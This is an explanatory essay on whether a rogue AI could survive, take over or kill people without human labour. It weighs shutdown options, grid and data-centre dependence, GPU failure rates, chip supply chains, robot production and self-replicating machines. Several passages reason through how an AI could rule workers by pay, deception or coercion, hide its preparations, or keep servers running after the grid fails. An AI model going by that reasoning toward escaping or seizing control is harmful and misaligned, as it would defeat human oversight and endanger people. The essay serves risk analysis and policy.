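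How much harm a shutdown would do depends on how many jobs people have given to AI by then. People can accept great hardship when the danger is visible, as they did in the spring of 2020, when governments told roughly half of the world's population to stay at home because of COVID-19. But they could still buy food, because supermarkets and power stations stayed open. If AI systems were running deliveries, payments and the grid, turning them off could kill people within days, and a government would have to be very sure of its evidence before ordering it.

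A shutdown is least disruptive early on, when AI does little essential work, but the evidence of danger is weak then and agreement is hard to get. Later the evidence may be overwhelming, but by then a shutdown may be extremely disruptive. Christiano proposed slowing down immediately, until people have built the means to slow down when they need to. He meant that developers should not train larger and smarter models in the meantime, not that people should give up AI.

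In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (RAND, 2025), Vermeer assessed three last resorts against a system that had already spread around the world. The first was to set off nuclear weapons high above the Earth, creating an electromagnetic pulse that could damage electronics over a wide area. The second was to shut down the global internet. The third was to release specialised AI programs that would hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computing power.

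He found none of them dependable. A pulse would have uncertain effects on well-protected equipment and could wreck the power grids that keep people alive. Shutting down the internet would require thousands of separate operators to coordinate, which they normally do over the internet. A program that could hunt a capable AI across the world's computers would itself have to be capable and hard to stop, so it might become a second rogue system.

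All three options assume that the rogue system is everywhere. If it still depended on particular data centres, people could fight it with much less collateral damage by cutting the power to those buildings, bombing them, or refusing to repair them.

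## What AI systems need from people to keep running

People could hurt a rogue AI by refusing to repair its data centres, because AI systems cannot yet do the repairs themselves. In an essay for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, Jeffrey Heninger uses this dependence to argue against a claim by Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. Heninger points out that the AI would then lose too, because its hardware would stop working with nobody left to run the power stations or make spare parts. He writes that "murdering all humans is suicide" for an AI in anything like today's society.

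Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, came to a similar view by considering what robots could not do. When he wrote, few if any could repair overhead power lines or buried fibre-optic cables, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. A rogue AI would start without the labour, infrastructure and natural resources needed to control the world.

This objection applies however intelligent the AI is. A superintelligence might know exactly how to replace a substation transformer, but it would still need people to move the transformer, which can weigh more than 100 tonnes.

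### Electricity and cooling

An AI that lost its workers would run short of electricity first. Software already does much of the second-to-second balancing of a power grid, but people supply the fuel, repair faults and cut back trees near the lines. In August 2003, overloaded power lines in Ohio sagged into trees while a software fault kept alarms from reaching the operators. Although the grid was fully staffed, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power little more than an hour after the first of those lines failed.

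Power stations would fail at different speeds without their staff. A coal plant may have weeks of coal in its yard, but people drive the bulldozers that move it to the conveyor. Gas plants could run until the pipelines lost pressure. A nuclear reactor holds enough fuel for a year or more, but it shuts down automatically when the grid around it becomes unstable. Dams and solar farms need the least attention, though many would disconnect automatically as the rest of the grid failed. Nobody has tested how long a national grid would run unattended, so any figure is a guess, but for most grids a few days seems much more likely than a few months.

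Data centres have backup batteries that last minutes and diesel generators that commonly have fuel for one to three days. They also need constant cooling, because chips under full load overheat within minutes if the fans or pumps stop. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, midday heat changed the speed of training by 1–2%, according to a passage from its report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Meta also found that tens of thousands of chips starting or stopping together could instantly change its power demand by tens of megawatts, which strains the grid. A large AI would therefore make an unattended grid even less stable.

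An AI that planned ahead could do better. One reader complained that Heninger overstated the difficulties because he had not tried to think like an AI that wanted to solve them. Such an AI could, for instance, prepare four servers with 32 chips in total, which might draw 50 kilowatts including cooling. In a sunny place, batteries and enough solar panels to cover a supermarket roof could supply that day and night. But those servers might run only about 100 AI agents. A million agents on similar hardware would need about 500 megawatts, or half the output of a large nuclear reactor. Preparation of this kind might keep a small number of agents running after the grid failed, but not the huge workforce that makes a takeover plausible.

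### Repairs

Data centre technicians replace chips, fans, cables and power supplies, but some of their work is on software, and an AI could do some of that itself. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) examines maintenance records from a cluster of more than 1,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI systems, at the Chinese company ByteDance. Software faults accounted for 46% of the records, hardware faults for 41%, and problems with the building or its environment for 13%. An AI with administrator access could in principle fix many of the software faults.

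Some hardware errors also need only a restart. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) followed 1,168 GPUs in Delta, an American supercomputer. Certain errors disabled a GPU until somebody reset it or rebooted the machine, which in one case took 23 hours. One memory error lasted 17 days because the monitoring did not prompt anyone to reset the GPU sooner. An AI could monitor the GPUs more closely and send the reset command itself.

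It could not replace a chip that kept failing, which Delta's engineers also had to do. Data centres sometimes need outside technicians as well as their own. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of roughly 2,000 AI chips where the speed of repairs depended mainly on the schedule of the outside firm that serviced them.

### How fast the chips would die

Heninger gives the lifetime of a GPU as about 5–7 years. A gradual rate of loss is more useful for working out how long an AI could last. Suppose that 9% of chips fail each year and nobody replaces them. The share still working after *t* years is 0.91 to the power *t*, so half remain when:

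t = ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.91 ≈ 7.3 years

The 9% figure comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs. Over 54 days, faulty GPUs interrupted the training 148 times and faulty memory 72 times, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions*. The market research firm TrendForce cites a calculation that converts these counts to a yearly failure rate of about 9%. Many chips work again after a restart, however, so an interruption does not necessarily mean a dead chip. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* gives a higher rate, one failure per GPU every 50,000 hours. That matches the rate obtained by counting all 419 unplanned interruptions in Meta's training, including those caused by software and network faults.

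The best long-term record of GPU failures comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that ran for nearly seven years. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) analysed its 18,688 GPUs, which had more than 100,000 years of combined use. *SSH-Net* (2026), a later statistical study of the same data, counts 4,220 first failures among 19,319 original and replacement GPUs. Dividing the failures by the years of use gives a loss of about 4% a year.

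*GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation by AI, draws a much higher failure rate from the Titan study, about 0.3 a year, because it says the GPUs lasted 2.8 years on average before failing. At a steady rate, an average life of 2.8 years would mean that nearly 90% of the GPUs failed within six years, but the count in *SSH-Net* comes to 22%. The 2.8 years may be the average for only the GPUs that failed. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, reads a chart from the Titan study as showing that more than 95% of the GPUs in the best-cooled positions were still working after three years.

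IBM reported the highest rate, with hardware failures of 2–5% a month in its AI clusters, many of them needing repair by the manufacturer. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from such failures, cites the figure. The table shows what each rate would mean if every failure were permanent.

| Basis of the estimate | Loss per year | Time until half are gone |
|---|---|---|
| Titan, first failures counted in *SSH-Net* | 4% | 17 years |
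| Meta, GPU and memory interruptions | 9% | 7 years |
| Meta, all unplanned interruptions | 16% | 4 years |
| Titan, as read in *GATE* | about 30% | about 2 years |
| IBM, all hardware failures | 22–46% | 1–3 years |

I put most weight on the Titan count because it covers the longest period and counts failed GPUs rather than interrupted work. It may still understate how often GPUs would fail in an abandoned data centre. Titan's chips were older and used less power than today's, and Ostrouchov and colleagues found that their reliability depended heavily on how well the cooling removed heat. Without technicians, the cooling would get worse.

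Even at IBM's highest failure rate, half the chips would still work after a year, while the power would probably fail within days. Chip failures would therefore matter mainly to an AI that had kept its electricity. If that AI lost 9% of its chips a year and started with twice as many as it needed, it would have enough for about seven years. Planned Obsolescence suggests that AI systems could at first increase their numbers by making their code more efficient or compressing themselves into smaller models. The same methods would let them keep running on fewer chips, but only until they ran out of improvements.

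### Factories, mines and ships

Replacing the chips is far harder than repairing a server. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Its factories rely on lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon with light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced kind. Other firms in several countries supply the mirrors, gases and chemicals. Heninger calls this one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, with only a few important companies at each step.

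A chip factory would stop soon after its staff left, and would be hard to restart. In February 2021, a winter storm cut off the power to Samsung's factory in Austin, Texas. Although all its engineers were available, the factory took more than a month to return to normal production.

AI systems also depend on mines, refineries, ports and trucks further back in the supply chain. Planned Obsolescence mentions the high-purity quartz needed to make chips, much of which comes from one small town in North Carolina. When Hurricane Helene stopped the mines there for about two weeks in 2024, chip factories kept running on the material they had in stock. Lee gives the example of a mine in Chile. If AI systems need something from it, people have to be there to do the work that machines can't.

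These industries matter less urgently than the grid. Data centres need new chips only to grow or to replace failed ones, so they could run for years after the last mine closed if the power stayed on. An AI that had lost its human workers would therefore have to restore electricity within days, and rebuild a worldwide industry before too many of its chips failed.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

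Rebuilding the chip industry would take machines, manuals and tacit knowledge, which is know-how that workers have but have not written down. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee discuss what would happen if every employee of the semiconductor industry disappeared but the equipment and textbooks remained. Lee thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular problem. In a reply to readers of Understanding AI, Lee adds that some workers could not put this knowledge into words if they tried. He also thinks a company would become suspicious if a stranger asked many of its employees oddly specific questions.

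In the 2000s, the American government needed more Fogbank, a secret material used in nuclear weapons that it had last produced in the 1980s. Most of the original workers had gone and the records were incomplete. Engineers carefully rebuilt the process, but the product was not right. They eventually discovered that the original material had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so the engineers could not have learned this from interviews or manuals.

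Cotra has two replies to Lee. The first is that AI systems may already have this knowledge by the time they need it. Automating the work of a Taiwanese technician would be profitable, so companies would train AI systems to do it. Lee wasn't sure it would be so profitable, because a factory might not run much faster without its people. Cotra answered that the profit would come from building more factories, since AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can supply. I think her argument is stronger than Lee's for chip factories. But Clara Collier, who was interviewing them, pointed out that there might be less incentive to automate production of the thousands of components further up the supply chain. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do that work, so her first reply partly depends on how soon such robots arrive.

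Her second reply is that AI systems may become good enough at learning to work things out for themselves. They would read the textbooks, do a job badly at first and improve by trial and error. The engineers who made Fogbank eventually succeeded this way, but it took them years. Faster thinking would shorten only part of that time. An advanced chip spends about three months in the factory, so an AI that needed to test finished chips could go through only about four rounds of changes a year, though it could run many experiments at once in each round and inspect the chips partway through.

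Suppose restarting the chip industry took 20 years, in line with Lee's "decades". At the end, 15% of the original chips would still work if 9% failed each year, or 44% if 4% failed each year. A lack of tacit knowledge alone might therefore not be enough to shut down an AI that began with a large stock of chips. The AI would also need electricity and capable robots throughout those 20 years, and the robots would wear out too.

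### How many people AI needs

Cotra guesses that AI systems now depend on tens of millions of people, and Lee agreed. Neither knew of a detailed map of this labour. Cotra would like somebody to record what people do at each step of the chain, what robots do, and how many people could die without affecting the AI systems.

The number of people AI systems need depends partly on whom we count. TSMC employs more than 80,000 people and ASML more than 40,000, so the best-known companies account for only a small part of a total in the tens of millions. Most of the rest would be miners, drivers, electricians and workers at ordinary suppliers. All of these people need food, housing and medical care, so a generous count would include farmers and nurses too. A stricter count would include only the people needed to keep the existing data centres running for another month, who must be far fewer.

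Cotra and Lee also disagree about how quickly the number of people needed could fall. Cotra finds it plausible that millions of robots could one day sustain a large AI population with only thousands of human helpers doing the odd jobs the robots couldn't. Lee doubts it because those jobs are scattered around the world. A robot may do 99% of the work at a mine or on a telephone pole, but somebody has to be nearby for the other 1%. When he added up such jobs, he was unsure whether the total would be millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

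### Killing people and ruling them

The objection is very strong against an AI that tries to kill everyone before it can maintain itself. Vermeer thought an extinction attempt would need four things, including the ability to keep running without human support. If the grid failed within days, most of the AI's copies would stop while many people in remote places were still alive.

An AI that depends on people might still try to take over. Heninger assumes that it has long-term goals and therefore cares about surviving. An AI without such goals might destroy itself along with everyone else, though he thinks it would also have less reason to seek power. An AI might also overestimate its abilities. Heninger argues that a careful AI would first test whether it could run a power grid and make chips, and that people could detect these tests more easily than lies about its goals. Lee makes a similar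 point about secret robot factories, which would need permits, supplies and a large workforce who might wonder what they were building. Both arguments assume that the AI has to work in secret. If companies automate their mines and factories for profit, everyone will see the preparations, but few people will have a reason to stop them.

The objection is much weaker against an AI that wants to rule people, because such an AI can pay, deceive or coerce its workers. Heninger replies that it would need the cooperation of everyone with the relevant skills, all over the world, which is much harder to get than the help of a chosen few. But most of those people wouldn't have to agree to anything new. A copper miner in Chile may already supply data centres without having any opinion about AI. If his wages kept arriving after a takeover, he could keep working, and he might have to so he could feed his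 family. The AI would only need to stop the people who might organise a mass refusal.

Lee agrees that an AI could in theory run a whole society through people wearing cameras and earpieces that told them exactly what to do, possibly a decade or more before robots could replace them. But he thinks this would take tens of millions of people, and he says, "I don't think the humans in that scenario would put up with that", adding that he hopes they wouldn't.

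Some historical evidence supports him. In September 1944, about 30,000 Dutch railway workers went on strike against the German occupation at the request of their government in exile, and many stayed in hiding until the war ended. But the strike did not end the occupation. The Germans brought in their own railway staff and blocked food shipments for several weeks, and about 20,000 Dutch people died in the famine that winter. An AI without robots would have no replacement staff, so a strike could do it far more damage. But strikers who shut down the power grid would also cut off their own families' electricity, so the AI would only need people to fear a blackout more than its rule. The Spaniards in Mexico likewise depended on local labour and stayed in power.

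An AI that depends on people for physical work is therefore unlikely to plan their early extinction, but it could still take over, perhaps long before any extinction. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* points out that an AI in firm control would be in no hurry. However, the people it ruled would be safe from extermination only while it needed them.

People would also lose bargaining power as an AI needed fewer of them. An AI could hardly watch tens of millions of workers closely enough to prevent every strike and act of sabotage. Cotra notes that once it needed only thousands or hundreds, coerced people or willing defectors might be enough. Lee's preferred defence is to keep AI systems from controlling weapons and essential infrastructure. One of his readers suggested banning robots with human dexterity so that computers would always need people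 to maintain them. Another replied that this would mean giving up much of what AI and robots could add to the economy. Any country that imposed such a ban would also have to trust its rivals to do the same.

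## How fast robots and automated factories could replace human labour

A ban on dexterous robots would change little today, because no robot on sale can do the general work of a technician or an electrician. Factories already use simpler robots. They had 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, 9% more than the year before, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a release from the robot makers' trade body, IFR. Most are arms fixed in one place that repeat a few movements.

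Humanoid robots get more attention because they could use the same stairs, doors and tools as people, so they might take over jobs without anyone rebuilding the workplace. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* said in 2025 that no humanoid robot was yet capable, efficient and safe.

### Humanoid robots in late 2026

Estimates of how many humanoid robots companies made in 2025 range from about 16,000 (Denain and Rivière, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, 2026) to more than 20,000 (Interact Analysis, *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025, but commercial deployments remain limited*, 2026). Production has grown quickly since. *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (Counterpoint Research, 2026) counts more than 22,000 shipped in the first half of 2026 and forecasts over 50,000 for the whole year. Estimates may differ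 partly because companies disagree about what a humanoid is. The Chinese maker Unitree objects when its rival Agibot includes wheeled robots with a human-like upper body (El Diario Web, *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año*, 2026).

Humanoid robots are already cheap. The research firm IDC estimates that sales of about 18,000 humanoids brought in $440 million in 2025 (CGTN, 2026), which works out at roughly $24,000 each. Unitree's child-sized G1 sells for around $13,500.

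Few of these robots do ordinary work. Counterpoint found that more than 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research or data collection for training other robots. Manufacturing took 13% and warehouses 5%. A rival firm, Smart Analytics Global, puts industrial and commercial uses above 70%, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). Both figures could be right if "commercial" includes robots that dance at events or greet shoppers. In December, Counterpoint's Ethan Qi said factory and warehouse use was still at the proof-of-concept stage, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026).

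Interact Analysis estimates that only about 10% of the humanoids made in 2025 went into real-world use, mostly in small trials that depended on subsidies or on investors with other motives. It expects most humanoids to remain only partly autonomous for now, relying on fixed rules or a remote human operator for some tasks. A robot can work unaided, pay for itself or switch between many tasks, but humanoids struggle to do all three at once.

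How long humanoid robots last is much less clear. Interact Analysis lists poor hardware endurance among their main technical problems but gives no figure for their lifetime. Market researchers mostly count robots shipped, which does not show how many of the humanoids made in 2025 still work.

Modern chip factories are far more automated than most workplaces. Vehicles on overhead rails carry silicon wafers between machines that need little attention while they run. In Cotra and Lee's discussion, Lee guesses that machines already do most of the routine work there and that people are needed mainly to fix things. If he is right, the work left to automate is mostly repair, which is the kind of work robots do worst.

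### Better bodies or better brains

Cotra thinks poor control software is the main reason humanoid robots are not very useful. If so, better software could quickly make existing robots useful, and companies would have a strong reason to build more. Lee thinks the robots' bodies are inadequate too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to lift something without crushing it, which is harder for robots than dancing.

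The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, takes this argument further. In Collier's summary, Brooks says robots lack even the sensors to record what a skilled hand feels, so their software has no suitable data to learn from. Others reply that robots could use different sensors. Driverless cars' cameras are worse than human eyes, but the cars also have radar and lidar, which measures distances with lasers.

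One way to test the two views is to have a person control the robot. If a skilled operator can do a job through the robot, its hardware is good enough and only the software is missing. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) points out that people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and that surgeons now operate through robots. People with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch, can farm and weld. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, concludes that hardware is not the bottleneck.

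These examples show that a good brain can make up for a clumsy hand. They are weaker evidence about humanoid robots, because a person with a hook still has a human shoulder and sense of balance, and usually another hand. We can also learn little from them about cost, because a hospital can afford to have engineers service its surgical robot.

Lee is at least as worried about durability. He imagines a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on its battery and needs repairs after a few days. A human body can work for decades, and it heals small cuts by itself. Binder's own calculation shows why this matters. He supposes that a $30,000 robot works around the clock in place of labour that costs $30 an hour:

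$30,000 ÷ $30 per hour = 1,000 hours ≈ 6 weeks

The robot saves its owner about $5,000 a week and pays for itself after six weeks. If it wore out after one week, the owner would lose most of what it cost, and better software alone would not make anyone buy a million of them.

Lee bases much of his caution on two cases. Six years before the interview, he went to see Starship's delivery robots, which carried lunches around a university at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee suspects that making them reliable and easy to repair took a lot of engineering, and that each delivery earned too little. His other case is the driverless taxi company Waymo. Ten years ago its software handled 99% of situations correctly, but nobody could predict how long the rest would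 take. The taxis now work, but Waymo will need several more years to build enough of them and get permission to use them.

Waymo's long delay was mostly due to software, as Cotra says, since carmakers had already been building good cars for a century. But Starship's robots support Lee, because they spread slowly even though they needed no major technological breakthrough. AI engineers might shorten both kinds of delay, but they could not make customers or regulators decide much faster. Lee therefore expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from the first humanoid with all the abilities of a human body to 100 million or a billion affordable ones.

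He does accept that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could be very useful, perhaps if people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs. Binder would remove the knobs and attach tools directly to a robotic arm. These changes make the objection about touch less serious, but they would require replacing or adapting a lot of equipment.

### From thousands of robots to a billion

Suppose factories make 10,000 robots in the first year and double their output every year. After *n* years they have made 10,000 × (2ⁿ − 1) robots in total, so:

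100 million robots: 2ⁿ ≈ 10,000, which gives n ≈ 13 years

1 billion robots: 2ⁿ ≈ 100,000, which gives n ≈ 17 years

Production of humanoid robots in 2026 is already higher than 10,000, and Counterpoint expects 50,000 for the year. If production doubled every year from there, the total built would reach 100 million around the end of 2036 and a billion in 2040.

The calculation ignores breakdowns, but they matter less than one might expect. When production doubles every year, half of all the robots ever made are less than a year old. If each lasted exactly a year, the number of working robots would reach any given level only one year later than if none broke down. If each lasted a week, the delay would be about six years. Short lifespans would slow growth more by putting off buyers, since production would then stop doubling.

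Production could also grow faster or slower than this. According to Denain and Rivière of the research group Epoch AI, humanoid production doubled every six months between 2022 and 2025. They consider that trend unreliable because it started from a few hundred robots and most buyers wanted them for research or publicity. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts more than 510,000 humanoids a year by 2030, which is close to yearly doubling. Interact Analysis forecasts much slower growth, with shipments for real-world uses passing 700,000 a year by 2035. Yearly doubling from 2026 would give more than 25 million by then.

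A sudden improvement in what robots can do might speed up automation, but manufacturers would soon run short of parts. The scarcest are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A typical humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world makes enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if humanoids got all of them. Better hands would make the shortage worse. Tesla's current humanoid has about 50 motorised parts in each hand, and if other makers copied that design, each robot might need three times as many reducers.

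Manufacturers would also need new buildings. A car factory, which is fairly similar to a humanoid factory, can be built in six to nine months in China but usually takes two years or more in the West. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 times the floor space of Tesla's Texas factory.

Denain and Rivière looked at wartime industry to see how fast robot production could grow in a rush. American production of fighter planes grew by 25% a year before the Second World War, then nearly tripled each year. If demand for robots surged at the end of 2027, they think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million. Their estimates assume that human managers and workers run the expansion, and mostly leave out the possibility that robots would help build more robots.

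### Factories that build their own successors

At present a country cannot manufacture workers, so if it built too many factories, some would stand empty. If robots could build factories and also staff them, that limit would disappear. Imagine a self-contained unit of robots, factories, mines and power stations that can produce everything in it. If each unit makes *a* copies of itself a year, and a share *d* of all units wears out each year, the number grows at a rate of *a* − *d*, and:

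doubling time = ln 2 ÷ (a − d)

| Copies per unit per year (*a*) | Share wearing out per year (*d*) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 5 months |
| 1 | 0.2 | 10 months |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.3 years |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 14 years |
| 0.13 (industrial robots in 2025) | 0.04 | 8 years |

The last row comes from the IFR figures. Factories installed about 13 new robots in 2025 for every 100 they already had, and the total grew by 9%, so about 4% must have gone out of use. People build these robots and decide how many to buy, so the robots do not reproduce themselves.

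The value of *a* has to cover the whole unit. A robot factory might make thousands of robots a year, but if it has to wait three years for a new power station, that wait limits how fast the whole unit can grow. If *a* fell below *d*, the machines would wear out faster than they could build replacements, and an AI that depended on them would slowly shut down.

Binder estimates how fast a whole economy could grow, using American government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment it owns. He finds that a fully automated economy using the production methods of 2017 could double its output in about a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction time. It could grow this fast because it could reinvest nearly everything it made. The present economy consumes about four-fifths of its output, and most of the rest replaces things that have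 worn out.

Binder expects a slower start because few automated factories exist. Electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and two years the second. He assumes from the beginning that AI can do all the cognitive work people do, and argues that such an AI could also operate robots. His tables cannot show whether that assumption is true or when it might become true.

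In *The Industrial Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson (2025) expect industrial growth in three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers. The best manual workers are perhaps two to six times as productive as average ones, and AI could bring most people closer to their level. Companies would also run better, and people who had lost office jobs could move into manual work. Hadshar and Davidson guess that physical output would rise about tenfold. In the second stage, robots do all the physical work, including making more robots, and their number doubles roughly every year at first, compared with six years for the most recent doubling of the world's robots. The third stage relies on tiny machines that nobody has built. Hadshar and Davidson suggest, based on the breeding rates of flies and rats, that the number of these machines might double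 in days or weeks.

They also expect growth to speed up as robots become cheaper to make. In the economy as a whole, costs have halved after about three doublings of production, and robots that cost half as much to make could multiply twice as fast. If the first three doublings took a year each, the next three would take six months each and the three after that three months each. The total time for all future doublings would then be:

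3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6 years

On this forecast, the number of robots would be infinite after six years, which is impossible. Energy, materials or space would run short at some point, so the forecast depends heavily on how early that happens. In a later podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling and the limits set by natural resources.

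Some readers of the paper thought its timeline much too slow for a superintelligence, which might skip large robots altogether. Another thought it too fast, because a solar panel made with current technology takes about a year to collect the energy needed to make a new one, so a solar-powered factory could hardly double every month. Others replied that fusion might replace solar power, and that duckweed, a small water plant, also runs on sunlight and can double within days. These replies may be right about what is physically possible, but the first automated factories would have to use power sources that already exist.

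Another reader argued that cheap robot labour would make land, energy and raw materials extremely expensive. Binder's tables suggest that these higher prices alone would not slow growth much, because mining makes up only about 1% of output. New mines also take years to build, but this need not stop the robots from doubling every year. If a mine took three years to build, an economy that had grown eightfold in that time could then start eight times as many mines.

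The first stage is more doubtful. One reader didn't think the manual workforce could double quickly, because many office workers would rather be unemployed than do manual work. This stage would also make AI systems more dependent on people for a while, since human workers would produce all the extra output.

### The last 1%

Suppose a product takes 100 hours of human work and machines take over 99 of them. Each product still needs one hour from a person, so a worker's output can rise at most a hundredfold, however fast the machines become. In general:

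largest possible rise in output per worker = 1 ÷ share of the work that people must do

Economists call the tasks that nobody can automate bottlenecks or weak links. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites a model by Jones and Tonetti in which automation causes explosive growth only if it removes every weak link. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another model in which growth can be explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), people keep some jobs forever if even one essential physical task would take unlimited computing power to automate. The paper assumes that such tasks exist but does not identify one.

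Binder thinks such limits matter little. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before running short of people. If output doubled every year, that growth would take a little over four years, and he expects AI to have automated the remaining tasks by then.

This is a good reply about economic growth but a poor one about independence from people. An economy that has automated 99% of its work may be a hundred times richer, yet it would still stop if everyone died. Growth could also cancel out progress towards independence. Cotra guesses that AI systems need the work of tens of millions of people today. If machines took over 99% of that work, the same AI population would need only hundreds of thousands of people. But if the AI population then grew a hundredfold, it would need tens of millions again, all doing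 jobs that machines could not.

It also matters what the last 1% consists of. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* expects it to be human checking of the machines' work. That would hold back a company that has to answer to customers and courts. AI systems that had taken over could skip the checks, but they would still need to make physical repairs, such as fixing a pump.

Lee expects people to keep such jobs for a long time because of the cost of machines. For most tasks, a simple robot can already do 90% of the work more cheaply than a humanoid and with fewer breakdowns, as long as someone puts a box of parts next to it so that it doesn't need to walk. Lee therefore predicts that companies will automate 95–99% of a job, hire a person for the rest, and expand by adding more robots and more people. Sales so far fit this prediction. Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025,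 while only about 2,000 of the humanoids made that year went into real-world use.

Lee says he would change his mind if employers started using humanoids as direct replacements for more and more workers. In that case, he thinks automation could reach 100% after a decade or so. Cotra expects something like this. She thinks specialised machines will do the easier physical tasks, and general-purpose robots will then learn most of the others together. She compares this with software, where programmers first wrote special programs for arithmetic and chess, and general models later learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time.

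Lee's argument applies to companies that can hire people and want the cheapest option. An AI that wanted to be independent of people might pay ten times a worker's wage to automate the same job, much as governments pay extra to make weapons at home to avoid relying on a rival. But it could do so only if robots capable of the job existed, and companies have little reason to develop them while people will do the work for less.

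## Whether new technology could make factories and robots unnecessary

A superintelligence might not need to wait for better robots if it could invent something that did their work. The usual suggestion is a microscopic machine, biological or artificial, that copies itself from common materials and then builds whatever the AI system needs. Such machines might replace the mines, factories and repair crews that AI systems rely on today.

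Very small machines could multiply quickly. A bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram. A tonne is 10¹⁸ times as much, so one bacterium would grow to a tonne of bacteria in about 60 doublings. At one doubling every four hours, that would take ten days, whereas the number of robots might double once a year. Real bacteria never keep this up for long, because they run out of food or something eats them. Artificial machines would run short of energy and materials too. But if these machines could multiply for even a few weeks, the hard part would be designing the first one and getting it to build something useful.

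### From a week's work to a research programme

In a chapter for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that could predict what shape a chain of amino acids will fold into to form a protein. The AI designs proteins that assemble into a crude machine, gets people who don't know what the proteins are for to make them, and uses the machine to build better machines. He thought this might take a fast-thinking AI about a week once it could predict how proteins fold.

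Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of most single proteins fairly accurately since 2020, but no such machine has followed. This suggests that folding was only one of the obstacles, though it isn't a direct test of Yudkowsky's idea, since AlphaFold does only one job and makes no plans. Designing dozens of new proteins that work together requires much more than predicting the shape of one.

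Cotra's 2026 version involves far more laboratory work. In her discussion with Lee, she imagines superintelligent systems directing people and robots in research that leads to small, self-replicating, "semi-biological" machines. Planned Obsolescence suggests that AI systems might eventually run inside something like bacteria that could copy itself within hours using abundant elements such as carbon and oxygen. Cotra thinks this could plausibly happen before robots make AI self-sufficient, and she finds it hard to assign that a very low probability.

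Lee agrees that enough smart AI would probably find a way to do without factories and robots, but he thinks this might require a different kind of technology that would take decades to develop. Cotra and Lee discuss how aeroplanes outdo birds in some ways, yet engineers are nowhere close to building a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch.

### What living cells prove

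Living cells are proof that microscopic machines can copy themselves from common materials and build large, complicated things. Biology already has some version of a power station, a factory and a computer. Trees collect their own solar energy, and a human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, grows from a single cell.

However, today's AI systems run on silicon chips, which no organism grows. To do without chip factories, an AI would have to make chips with microscopic machines or move to a biological or semi-biological computer that nobody knows how to build.

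The classic dispute about going beyond biology was between the engineer K. Eric Drexler and the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley. Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation* proposed "molecular assemblers" that could build almost anything by moving reactive molecules into exact positions. Smalley thought they were physically impossible. The magazine C&EN published their letters to each other in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003).

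Smalley argued that an assembler would need several tiny fingers to control the atoms in each reaction. The fingers would also be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit, and the atoms they moved would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes do precise chemistry without gripping each atom, because the atoms in a molecule stay bonded to their neighbours.

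Smalley accepted the point about enzymes and used it to make a better objection. The enzymes we know work in water, he argued, so they cannot make anything that is unstable in water. Biology cannot make steel, titanium or a crystal of silicon. A machine that worked like a cell would have the same limits, and one that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries".

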